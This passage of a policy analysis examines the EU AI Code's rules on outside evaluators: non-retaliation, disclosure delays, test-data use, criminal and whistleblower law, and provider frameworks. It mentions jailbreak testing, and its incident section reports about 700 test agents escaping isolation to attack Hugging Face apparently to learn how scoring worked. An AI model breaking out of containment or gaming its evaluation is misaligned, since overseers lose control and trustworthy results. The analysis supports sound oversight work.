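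OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March, but it also excluded jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. Researchers who join OpenAI's bounty for biological risks must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, criticized OpenAI for such secrecy in 2023. She said that the best researchers refuse to sign these agreements for a reward that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about problems a company chooses not to fix (Culafi, 2023).

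### The non-retaliation commitment and its five conditions

The promise of no "legal or technical retaliation" covers both an evaluator's testing and the publication of the findings, as long as the evaluator meets five conditions:

| Condition | Conduct that keeps it | Conduct that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory expressly permits it | Running a large test within the agreed rate limit | Flooding the API with requests to see when it fails |
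| Do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If such data turn up, collect only what is necessary, do not spread them and delete them as soon as legally feasible | Noting that the model revealed a customer's medical letter, then deleting the letter | Extracting more letters and quoting them in the report |
| Do not intentionally use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | Running an exploit written by the model in a sealed test network | Running the same exploit against a hospital |
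| Do not use findings to threaten the signatory, users or others in the value chain | Telling the signatory the publication date under the agreed procedure | Demanding €50,000 to keep quiet |
| Follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure | Reporting a jailbreak through the procedure and waiting for the period to end | Posting the jailbreak online the same afternoon |

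The conditions on availability, user data and public safety concern only intentional conduct. If a model under test unexpectedly attacks a real company, as happened in several tests in 2026, the evaluator does not lose protection. It is less clear whether an evaluator keeps protection after knowingly connecting a helpful-only version to the open internet without any monitoring, because that decision may itself count as endangering the public. In either case, the signatory can pause access while the evaluator repairs the test environment. A pause is not retaliation if the signatory would impose the same one on any other evaluator and ends it once the repair is complete.

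Evaluators can apply ordinary pressure without breaching the condition on threats. They may announce a publication date, because the Code expressly exempts disclosure under pre-agreed policies and timelines. Reporting a problem to the AI Office is not a threat either. Offering to stay silent in exchange for money, a contract or a change to the product is much riskier.

None of the five conditions depends on the signatory's "sole discretion", which is a clear improvement on Anthropic's policies. A signatory that cuts off an evaluator must be able to point to something the evaluator did. But the Code names no one to settle factual disputes and provides no appeal.

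"Legal or technical" retaliation plainly includes lawsuits, closed accounts and deliberately slowed connections. A signatory could probably still refuse to hire a critic, end their research grant or reject their next application without breaking its promise. In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker mentioned that researchers fear losing the chance of a job at the companies they test.

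Automatic bans are a more common problem. An abuse filter may close an evaluator's account after a hundred requests for malware, without anyone at the company intending to punish the evaluator. Calling this retaliation would be odd, but if the company learns of the mistake and leaves the account closed, it is choosing to penalise the testing. Signatories can avoid the problem by exempting evaluators' accounts from automatic bans and giving evaluators a contact who can restore access quickly.

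### Publication after 30 business days

A signatory may delay publication for up to 30 business days from the date on which it "is made aware of the findings". If an evaluator reports a jailbreak on Monday 7 June 2027, this period ends on Monday 19 July, ignoring public holidays, and the evaluator is then free to publish. The usual 90-day period for security flaws would end on 5 September.

The Code does not specify whose public holidays count. On a US calendar, two federal holidays fall on weekdays in this period, so the date would move to 21 July. The signatory and the evaluator should agree on a date when the report arrives.

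The period starts when the evaluator reports the flaw, whether or not the signatory has confirmed it or started to fix it. Otherwise the signatory could extend the period by not answering. Each later finding has its own period, so if the evaluator reports a second jailbreak on 5 July, the signatory can delay its publication until 16 August but must still allow publication of the first on 19 July. Evaluators should therefore report findings as they make them and keep proof of the reporting date.

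Thirty business days is a maximum, and a signatory can agree to earlier publication. A wait that long makes little difference to an academic whose paper will spend months in peer review, but it matters a great deal to a journalist, or to a researcher who wants to warn users about a model before its successor replaces it.

The Code sets no upper limit on a longer, "exceptionally necessary" delay and does not specify who decides whether it is necessary. In practice, the signatory will decide first. Its reason has to be comparably serious to the Code's example, a material increase in systemic risk, so embarrassment or an approaching product launch would not be enough.

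Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model give usable instructions for a nerve agent, and the provider needs three months to retrain the model. The provider has good grounds for keeping the prompt secret during that time, but not for suppressing the fact that the safeguards failed in 31 of 100 attempts, because that figure does not help an attacker much. "Exceptionally necessary" is best read as covering only the dangerous details, so the evaluator can publish the rest on time.

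Providers have legitimate reasons to want some delay. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure to prevent harm to its services, customers and other parties. But its policies on security flaws also require researchers to disclose nothing until Anthropic has responded in writing, and set no deadline for the response. A signatory could not impose such a rule, or an indefinite non-disclosure agreement, on evaluators under Measure 3.5. If its procedure contained either, an evaluator who reported the findings and waited 30 business days could still argue strongly that they had met the condition, since the signatory could hardly rely on a procedure that broke its own commitment.

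It is less certain whether evaluators have to report findings that are not vulnerabilities. A study of how persuasive a model is, for example, may reveal a serious risk but no flaw that the provider could fix. The procedure is for "vulnerability disclosure", but the limit on delay refers to "findings" in general. The cautious course is to submit the whole study, which delays the evaluator by at most about six weeks.

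### What signatories may do with test data

Signatories may use evaluation results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A signatory's safety team can therefore study the results and fix a weakness, but it should not pass them to the sales department to improve a product or to the press office to prepare a rebuttal before the evaluator publishes.

The ban on training on test data without the evaluator's express permission matters because such training can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and 400 of them work. If the provider trains the model to refuse those exact prompts, the next test may find no successes, even though reworded versions still work a fifth of the time. The evaluator would lose a test that took months to build, and the result would mislead the public.

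The ban on training does not cover small classifiers that block dangerous prompts, because the Code's glossary defines a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A signatory can therefore train such a classifier on the evaluator's prompts to mitigate risk. This may protect users, but it spoils the test in much the same way as training the model on them would. Evaluators can guard against this by holding back some of their prompts for later rounds.

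Appendix 3.5, which governs outside evaluation during a full risk assessment, is stricter than Measure 3.5. Signatories may not undermine the integrity of those evaluations by storing or analysing inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission, whereas Measure 3.5 requires permission only for training.

| What the signatory does with the inputs and outputs | Measure 3.5 | Appendix 3.5 |
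|---|---|---|
| Stores them to investigate a risk | Allowed | Needs permission |
| Analyses them to repair a safeguard | Allowed | Needs permission |
| Analyses them for marketing | Not allowed | Needs permission |
| Trains the model on them | Needs permission | Needs permission, since training requires storing or analysing them |

The difference makes sense. Before release, a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model just enough to pass them. After release, the access is meant to inform the provider about risks, and the provider can hardly respond to results it is not allowed to examine. However, Measure 3.5 lets a provider read an evaluator's results in its own logs before the evaluator has finished. An evaluator who wants to prevent this can ask for the access agreement to include the stricter rule.

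Permission to train on test data has to be "express", so a general clause in the terms of service should not count. Admitting only evaluators who agree to such training would also defeat the purpose of requiring permission, and a signatory would find it hard to defend willingness to hand over test data as a suitable selection criterion.

Compliance is difficult to check from outside. Some evaluators put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their test files. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data. But a provider can remove the string, by accident or on purpose, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have been trained on the files.

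### Researchers who were never selected

Much testing of released models happens through ordinary paid accounts. People who test this way may be independent as the glossary defines it and may meet all five conditions, but the non-retaliation commitment does not necessarily cover them, even though the disclosure procedure must be public.

The promise in Measure 3.5 protects "the independent external evaluators", which refers back to the people whom the signatory has selected and given access, and one of its conditions concerns what they do with "their access". On the better reading, the measure does not protect a researcher who was never selected or whose application failed. The same applies to people who test an open model they have downloaded, unless the signatory treats the download as its way of providing access under the commitment.

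The Code differs most from the proposal by Longpre and colleagues in whom it protects. The proposal would protect anyone who followed the rules, but under the Code the signatory chooses the people against whom it may not retaliate. Researchers who aren't selected have to rely on the company's own policies, which often exclude this kind of testing. A signatory could easily fix this by promising not to retaliate against anyone who meets the five conditions.

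### Can an evaluator enforce the promise?

Evaluators are not parties to the Code. If a signatory closes an evaluator's account in retaliation for a critical report, the evaluator can tell the AI Office but cannot require it to order the account restored.

The access agreement offers a better route. Independence under the glossary already involves contractual safeguards, so there will normally be a contract, and the parties can write the Code's promises into it. The evaluator can then sue for breach like anyone else. The contract should cover at least:

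- the five conditions and the ban on retaliation;
- the date from which the 30 business days run, and who decides on a longer delay;
- the permitted uses of test data;
- the applicable law and the court, preferably in the evaluator's own country.

Without such a clause, an evaluator sued for breaching the signatory's terms of service could still argue that the signatory had publicly given up the right to sue. But national laws differ on when a public promise is binding, and a university's lawyers may be reluctant to rely on an argument that courts have not tested. Few researchers could afford the case anyway, so a promise that deters the signatory from suing is more useful to them than one that might help them win.

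### Prosecutors and computer-crime law

A company's promise not to sue does not protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbour would cover only civil liability. The US Justice Department partly filled this gap for conventional security research in 2022, when, according to CyberScoop, it announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over such research done in good faith.

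EU member states write and enforce their own criminal laws, but a 2013 directive sets minimum rules on illegal access to information systems. According to the European Parliament's (2013) summary, states must make such access an offence when it is intentional, "without right" and not minor. States may go further, so a test that is legal in one country can be an offence in another.

Selected evaluators are in a strong position under these rules because the signatory has allowed them to use the system, and they do not act "without right" while they stay within that permission. The contract should therefore state what they may do, including attempts to get round safeguards. The Code's wording is weaker on this point than the safe harbour proposal, because a promise not to retaliate does not expressly authorise anything, whereas Longpre and colleagues would have companies declare the research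 authorised.

The directive's recitals offer some help to researchers with ordinary accounts. In the version reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if it would be the only basis for the case. Someone who only persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question should therefore face little risk of prosecution under the directive. But recitals only guide interpretation, and breaking into the provider's servers to switch off a filter goes well beyond a breach of terms.

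Tests that overload a service carry a separate risk. Article 4 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires states to punish people who intentionally and without right seriously hinder or interrupt an information system, at least in cases that are not minor. The Code's condition on availability is similar. An evaluator who wants to test how a model behaves under extreme load needs express permission to satisfy both the Directive and the Code.

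The signatory's permission covers only its own systems. If a model under test breaks into another company's network, that company has not authorised the intrusion and can report it to the police. The evaluator's best defence is that the intrusion was unintentional, which is easier to show with records of a properly isolated test environment. Some content is also illegal to produce whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues single out image and video models, and suggest that governments may have to legislate for safe testing of illegal content.

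### Trade secrets and personal data

Evaluators with privileged access will see information a company regards as secret. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, rewards people who get a model to reveal proprietary information related to its reasoning, and evaluators routinely receive chains of thought under Measure 3.5. An evaluator may well want to quote them to show how a model came to deceive its user.

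EU trade-secret law generally allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless a contract restricts them. A broad confidentiality clause can take away that freedom. The law also has exceptions for freedom of expression and for revealing misconduct in the public interest. The Code helps protect the publication of findings, because a lawsuit over it would be legal retaliation. It would not protect an evaluator who published unrelated details of the model's architecture. The parties can avoid most disputes by agreeing in advance that the evaluator may quote as much of a chain of thought as is needed to support a finding.

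Personal data issues are harder to settle by contract because the rights belong to other people. During a test, a model may reproduce someone's address from its training data. The signatory can promise not to sue over this, but it cannot waive that person's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation or stop a data protection authority from investigating. Evaluators who store such outputs need a legal basis and must protect the data. HackerOne adds that some privacy laws leave unclear whether a researcher's access counts as a data breach that the company must report, and that clear authorisation may help distinguish research access from a breach.

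A third party, such as a cloud company that hosts the tests or a customer whose product looks unsafe in the report, can also sue the evaluator. The Code does not bind these third parties. HackerOne's standard commits signatories that adopt it to support researchers against third-party claims over authorised research, but Measure 3.5 contains no such commitment.

### Whistleblower law

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive gives the people it covers much more protection than the Code does. It prohibits almost any kind of retaliation, including blacklisting and the early termination of a contract. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the other side must prove that the harm had a different cause. A confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights.

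Two requirements limit how much the directive helps evaluators. The first is that the person must have learned of the infringement in a work-related context. An employee of the signatory clearly qualifies, and an evaluator working for it as a contractor very likely does too. A university researcher with free access has a reasonable argument, because the directive also protects some unpaid workers and the research is part of the person's job. Someone who tests a model at home on an ordinary account probably has no such argument.

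The report must also concern an infringement of the law. A model that gives dangerous answers is not necessarily unlawful, and a failure to follow the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. Whistleblower law would protect an evaluator who discovered that a company had concealed a serious incident from the AI Office, but usually not one who had only found a new jailbreak.

The directive also does not give a general right to publish. Whistleblowers normally have to report to an authority first and give it three months to act, or in some cases six, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or another exception applies. For most findings, the Code's period of 30 business days is shorter and easier to use.

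### Calls for stronger protection

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in drafting the Code, has asked for future versions to include "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators", both before and after a model's release. The request for protection before release is well founded, because Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators stricter control over their test data but neither bans retaliation nor sets a deadline after which they may publish. An evaluator who finds a serious problem just before a launch, when commercial pressure is greatest, depends entirely on the contract for protection and the right to publish.

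After release, the most useful additions would be an express authorisation of the testing, an independent appeal against suspensions and protection for unselected researchers who follow the rules. Protecting unselected researchers is the most difficult for providers, because a company that sees an unknown account asking for malware cannot tell at first whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. It is therefore fair to let companies suspend such accounts and review them afterwards. Evaluators whom the signatory has already vetted do not pose this problem, so they could have the authorisation and the appeal without any loss of security.

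## How outside findings reach risk decisions and the AI Office

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider is the first to act on an outside evaluator's finding, even though the finding concerns its own product. The AI Office normally learns of the finding from the provider.

Take a hypothetical company whose Model Report gives its model a score of 28 out of 100 on a set of cyberattack tasks. The company's Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk, places the next risk tier at 40. On 7 June 2027, an outside evaluator who has tested the least protected version with better tools reports a score of 45. Six steps follow, and at five of them the company needs nobody else's agreement:

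| Step | What the provider alone decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the finding | Whether to repeat the test and accept the result | None |
| Risk acceptance test (Measure 4.1) | The tiers, the safety margin and the weight of the finding | None |
| Response (Measure 4.2) | Which restrictions and mitigations are necessary | None |
| Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | Whether the finding materially undermines the earlier justification | "Reasonable amount of time" |
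| Internal approval | When to confirm the update | None |
| Delivery to the AI Office (Measure 7.7) | Nothing | Five business days after confirmation |

The AI Office can later ask for the records of these decisions and disagree with them, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

### Whether the risk is still acceptable

The company must consider the finding when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires that decision to take into account at least the information from the company's risk analysis, which includes post-market monitoring. But the Code does not require the company to repeat the test, reply to the evaluator or accept the score of 45.

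Suppose the company repeats the test and gets 37. That is still below the tier at 40, but Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. With a margin of 10 points, the original score of 28 counted as 38 and stayed below the tier, but 37 counts as 47, which is above it. The margin must reflect the possibility that tests understate a model's ability, and the Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as one consideration. A company that has just found that its own score was nine points too low would struggle to defend a margin of only 10.

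The company also chose the tier. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Nothing expressly prevents the company from moving the tier from 40 to 50 in response to the finding. It would have to record its reasons in the Framework's changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

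A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The Framework describes the safeguards required at each tier. If the company already has them in place, it may conclude that it can keep selling the model unchanged. The evaluator's test of the least protected version did not measure how well those safeguards work.

### Restricting, repairing or withdrawing the model

If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safety or security mitigations, and assess the risk again. In the example, the company might limit the model's cyber functions to vetted customers, train a new classifier and then test whether the classifier works.

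Signatories may proceed with making a model available only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. On a strict reading, a company must therefore remove the dangerous function or suspend sales while it works on a repair. This is the better reading, since a duty to stop would have little effect if sales could continue. However, the duty depends on the company's own determination, which gives it a commercial reason to dispute an outside finding or delay assessing it.

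### Updating the Model Report

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. One of the Code's examples is a development suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A score of 37 or 45 in place of 28 fits that example. The test is objective, so the AI Office could conclude that the grounds existed even if the signatory had decided they did not.

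These grounds also trigger a new full risk assessment, though the company does not have to repeat parts that are still sound. A single researcher's finding after release can therefore bring in the outside evaluators described in Appendix 3.5, who have stronger rights to information, time and engineering support.

For its most capable models, a signatory must in any case give the Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. The company would have a weak argument for this exemption if it claimed that its model could always solve 45 tasks and that only the measurement has changed. The Code's recitals call for an interpretation that helps assess and mitigate systemic risk, and exempting undiscovered abilities would hinder both.

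The five business days start when the update is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having received the required approvals under the company's own governance procedures. If testing, reassessment and approval take the company until Monday 20 September, the Office must have the update by 27 September. The evaluator can normally publish after 30 business days, in this case on 19 July, so the finding could be public ten weeks before the Office receives the formal update.

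The Code requires much faster reporting when harm has already occurred. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code sets no comparable deadline for reporting a high test score, which is evidence that a breach could happen.

### Whose reports the AI Office receives

Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include available outside reports in the Model Report only if they come from evaluators who take part in a full risk assessment under Appendix 3.5 or independent parties who review a company's security under Appendix 4.5. The requirement does not cover evaluators admitted under Measure 3.5, so the company in the example need not attach the evaluator's report or link to it.

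The result itself is harder to leave out, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and the company must bring that information up to date when it updates the report. It must also explain in the changelog why it made the update. The Office should therefore learn that an outsider obtained a score of 45, but it may learn this from the company's summary, alongside the company's reasons for preferring 37.

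Evaluators under Appendix 3.5 also benefit from two rules that have no clear counterpart for evaluators under Measure 3.5. Signatories must explain in the Model Report whether and how the Appendix 3.5 evaluators' input influenced the decision to proceed, and may have these evaluators send the Office a description of their access and resources directly. The drafters may have wanted to spare the Office dozens of reports of uneven quality on each model. A list of links to published findings would avoid most of that burden, and signatories could add one voluntarily.

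### Routes that bypass the provider

Publication is the most dependable route because it needs nobody's approval once the waiting period ends. Published findings can also reach the provider, since the Code suggests literature reviews as one way to gather information about risk, and signatories must review sources such as research papers when they look for serious incidents. This helps researchers whom no signatory has selected, because the reviews can include their papers too.

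An evaluator can also write to the AI Office, though the Code sets up no formal procedure for this and does not oblige the Office to reply. A useful letter would include the published claim, the new result, the tools used and enough sample transcripts for the Office to judge the difference. The Office could then ask the company for its records or, if the legal grounds exist, evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act.

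The third route is through the scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the provider. According to *Article 90* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this power has applied only since 2 August 2026.

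Evaluators cannot issue an alert, but they can take their evidence to a panel member. *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents* of the panel's rules lets members decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to issue it, or 31 votes on a panel of 60.

The score of 45 might not persuade 31 experts by itself, because it shows what the model can do without most of its safeguards. The evaluator would have a much stronger case if they could also show that ordinary customers can get the same help from the marketed version. Even then, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to, so this route depends on the Commission's discretion rather than the provider's.

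### What study after release can add

Pre-launch evaluators may have little more than 20 business days. Some important questions take much longer to answer, such as what people manage to do with a model's help and how long the model's influence on them lasts. Two large studies examined these questions, but neither is known to have used the access commitment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, where they worked without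 instruction on five tasks, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Models appeared more useful for single steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

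These results do not show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if models had doubled the success rate, with about 10 people finishing with models and 5 without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

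Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but participants in the study often received wrong DNA sequences from them and rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A provider that based its risk estimate on written tests alone might overestimate how much its model helps a beginner, so outside findings can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it.

The models ran without safety classifiers. The paper does not identify who switched them off, but such filters normally run on the companies' servers, so the companies very probably agreed to their removal. The paper does not describe the models as helpful-only versions, and they may have kept their trained refusals. Staff at all three companies helped with the study's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on the ten-member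 advisory board that authorised publication. Funders had no authority over the design, but an evaluator under Measure 3.5 should not accept terms that let a signatory veto publication.

Ordinary access can be enough to study harmful manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, a model raised average donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

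To find the cause, Hackenburg and colleagues also made the models write at human speed and length, and the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A provider could, for instance, test whether shorter answers on political topics reduce the effect, though they would be less useful to people who want detail.

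In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations from either. Tests that must finish before launch could not measure this decline, and a provider that used only the immediate result would overestimate the lasting change in opinion almost sevenfold.

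The UK AI Security Institute funded the persuasion research, and several of the researchers work there. They don't mention getting special access from providers or having safeguards lifted. They gave models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 written instructions on how to persuade. The access commitment would matter more for a study of deliberate deception, because a model on the market might refuse to deceive people.

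If a signatory defined a risk tier as "more persuasive than human experts", these results would be strong evidence that the tested models had reached it. Whether that amounts to systemic risk is less clear, because the Code is concerned with strategic distortion of beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers. Paid conversations with a median length of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce on that scale.

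### Investigating an incident

Outsiders can also investigate a particular event. On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published reports on a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while being tested. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

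Monitoring a marketed model involves running new tests to learn what customers could do with it, whereas an investigator has to reconstruct what particular agents did and needs the records of the event. Measure 3.5 provides access to models but not to a company's logs, and someone who queried the marketed model from a single account would be unlikely to have discovered a message board shared by hundreds of agents. The Code requires signatories to analyse the root cause of a serious incident, but not to let an outsider check the analysis.

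### What evaluators cannot see

The largest gap is in access to real users' conversations. Evaluators write their own prompts and see the model's answers, but they do not learn what other people ask, how often safeguards stop those people or what people do with the answers.

A risk estimate under the Code covers the probability of harm as well as its severity. Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that works in one attempt out of five. If users try it ten times a month, it succeeds about twice, but if they try it 50,000 times, it succeeds about 10,000 times. The evaluator can measure the success rate, but only the provider can count the attempts. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs and records of users who break the rules, but evaluators are not entitled to the results.

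Researchers can partly fill the gap by recruiting users. Hong and colleagues recorded an average of 23 prompts a day from each participant with access to models, and Hackenburg and colleagues could study every conversation in their experiments. But these people had agreed to take part and were paid. Someone planning an attack will not enrol in a study, and people may tell a chatbot things in private that they would never type in front of a researcher.

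Evaluators also see little of what other companies build with a provider's model. A customer may connect the model to its own databases and tools and give it instructions that nobody outside the company knows, so the finished product can behave quite differently from the version the evaluator tested. Evaluators cannot access models that a provider uses only internally.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, which can contain medical, legal and family secrets. But a signatory could still give evaluators monthly totals of the requests its filters blocked for each systemic risk and the accounts it closed as a result. These totals wouldn't reveal what any user wrote, so privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold them.

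## What providers and the AI Office have done so far

Researchers can't use the access commitment until a signatory publishes its selection criteria and its procedure for responsible disclosure, and gives them somewhere to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic both have public channels for reporting flaws. But neither selection criteria nor a way to apply appears in OpenAI's published framework for complying with the Code or in Anthropic's public overview of its work with outside evaluators.

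### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a Safety and Security Framework for the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the public summary of one such document and also serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

In Section 5, a single paragraph on external experts, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them to help assess systemic risk or judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. These experts may include independent evaluators, testers who attack the safeguards of a model near a new risk tier, and advisers to the internal group that assesses planned releases. OpenAI decides when to ask them. It does not promise free access to released models in this section or mention versions with fewer safeguards.

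The word "may" is weaker than what the Code requires even for testing before release, when providers must use outside evaluators unless the model is exempt or their search for evaluators fails. A summary need not repeat every commitment, and the full framework sent to the AI Office could describe an access programme in detail, but applicants cannot read that framework.

Other parts of the framework give good reasons for the access that section 5 leaves out. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. If so, outsiders should be able to keep testing after release. OpenAI also argues that post-release measures such as monitoring may address harmful manipulation better than pre-release evaluations. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not yet defined any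 tiers for it. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on the period after release, when the access commitment applies, to address one of the four risks that every signatory must consider, but it does not explain how independent researchers could contribute.

The framework's rules on updating the Model Report are also less favourable to outside findings than the Code's. OpenAI's examples of reasons for an update are further training that changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. They omit the case that matters most to evaluators, when the model hasn't changed but someone shows that the original assessment was wrong. OpenAI could still update the report for that reason, because the list only gives examples.

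For its most capable models, OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have "not materially changed". The Code requires an updated report every six months unless capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged (or another exception applies). If a model became more likely to deceive users without becoming more capable, the Code would require an update, but OpenAI's wording perhaps would not.

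The framework identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and the company responsible for complying with the Code, so European researchers know which company to approach. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to draw up a remediation plan if it finds it has not adhered to the Code. An applicant who gets no reply could therefore ask OpenAI Ireland to consider the lack of response in its next assessment.

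### METR's template

Companies that want to describe an access programme can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that anyone may copy, written as if by a hypothetical AI developer. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

METR interprets Measure 1.1 of the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the signatory will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. Measure 3.5, which covers researcher access, is part of Commitment 3, so on this reading a framework that does not mention researcher access is incomplete. But the Code requires only a "high-level description", which a company could provide in a short paragraph.

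Section 4.2 of the template contains most of what is missing from OpenAI's section 5. In it, the hypothetical developer promises all the free access listed in Measure 3.5 and repeats the Code's commitments on training, retaliation and publication delays.

A signatory should not copy the section word for word. It omits the rule that a signatory may use test results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Its non-retaliation promise also contains a drafting error. The promise protects evaluators "as long as" they "do not" do five things, and the fifth is to adhere to the company's disclosure procedure, so read literally it protects only evaluators who ignore that procedure. A court would probably correct this obvious mistake, but evaluators should not have to depend on that.

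More seriously, METR's template puts the qualifications from Appendix 3.5 in the same section as access after release. A company that adopted the text could apply them to every applicant under Measure 3.5, although the measure does not mention them. The template mentions published selection criteria but does not suggest any, and it has no application form or deadline for replies. Each company would have to add these itself, along with the number of evaluators and the size of their allowance.

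### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, mainly to comply with the Californian law, but wrote in its announcement that the document would also serve for "other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed capability tiers, mitigations, protection of the model's parameters and responses to safety incidents as the framework's main contents. It named the risks as cyberattacks, AI sabotage and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the framework also included harmful manipulation, the one risk that the Code requires every signatory to consider and that the announcement had omitted. Neither description mentions access for independent researchers.

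Anthropic already has several parts it would need for an access programme. In an overview of its voluntary commitments, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic names METR and the British and American government testing bodies among its external evaluators. It also lists bug bounties, a form for reporting security flaws and an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers can get free credits for its Claude models through separate access programmes.

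Credits pay for use of a model, but they don't give a researcher the hidden chains of thought, a version with fewer safeguards or protection from retaliation. The company could add these for researchers who met published criteria. It already has a similar process for cybersecurity professionals, who can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access to functions that its safeguards normally restrict.

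Anthropic's treatment of test data goes beyond what Measure 3.5 requires in one respect. Eligible external evaluations use API settings that prevent the company from storing inputs and outputs. An evaluator under Measure 3.5 could ask for the same settings.

Anthropic has a separate process for outside review of its own reasoning. Its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers how external reviewers are selected, when they do their work and what access they get. They assess Anthropic's Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and explain why the company considers the risks of its models acceptable. Such a review could expose weak arguments or missing evidence, but it is a different task from testing a released model on a question the researcher has chosen.

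Google announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign the Code, and said it hoped the Code would promote Europeans' access to secure, first-rate AI tools. A search on 4 December 2026 found no summary of a Google framework under the Code and no selection criteria for evaluators. The gaps at OpenAI and Google do not show whether or how Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI carried out the same commitment.

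### Testing by invitation at OpenAI

OpenAI does more with outside testers than its framework suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work:

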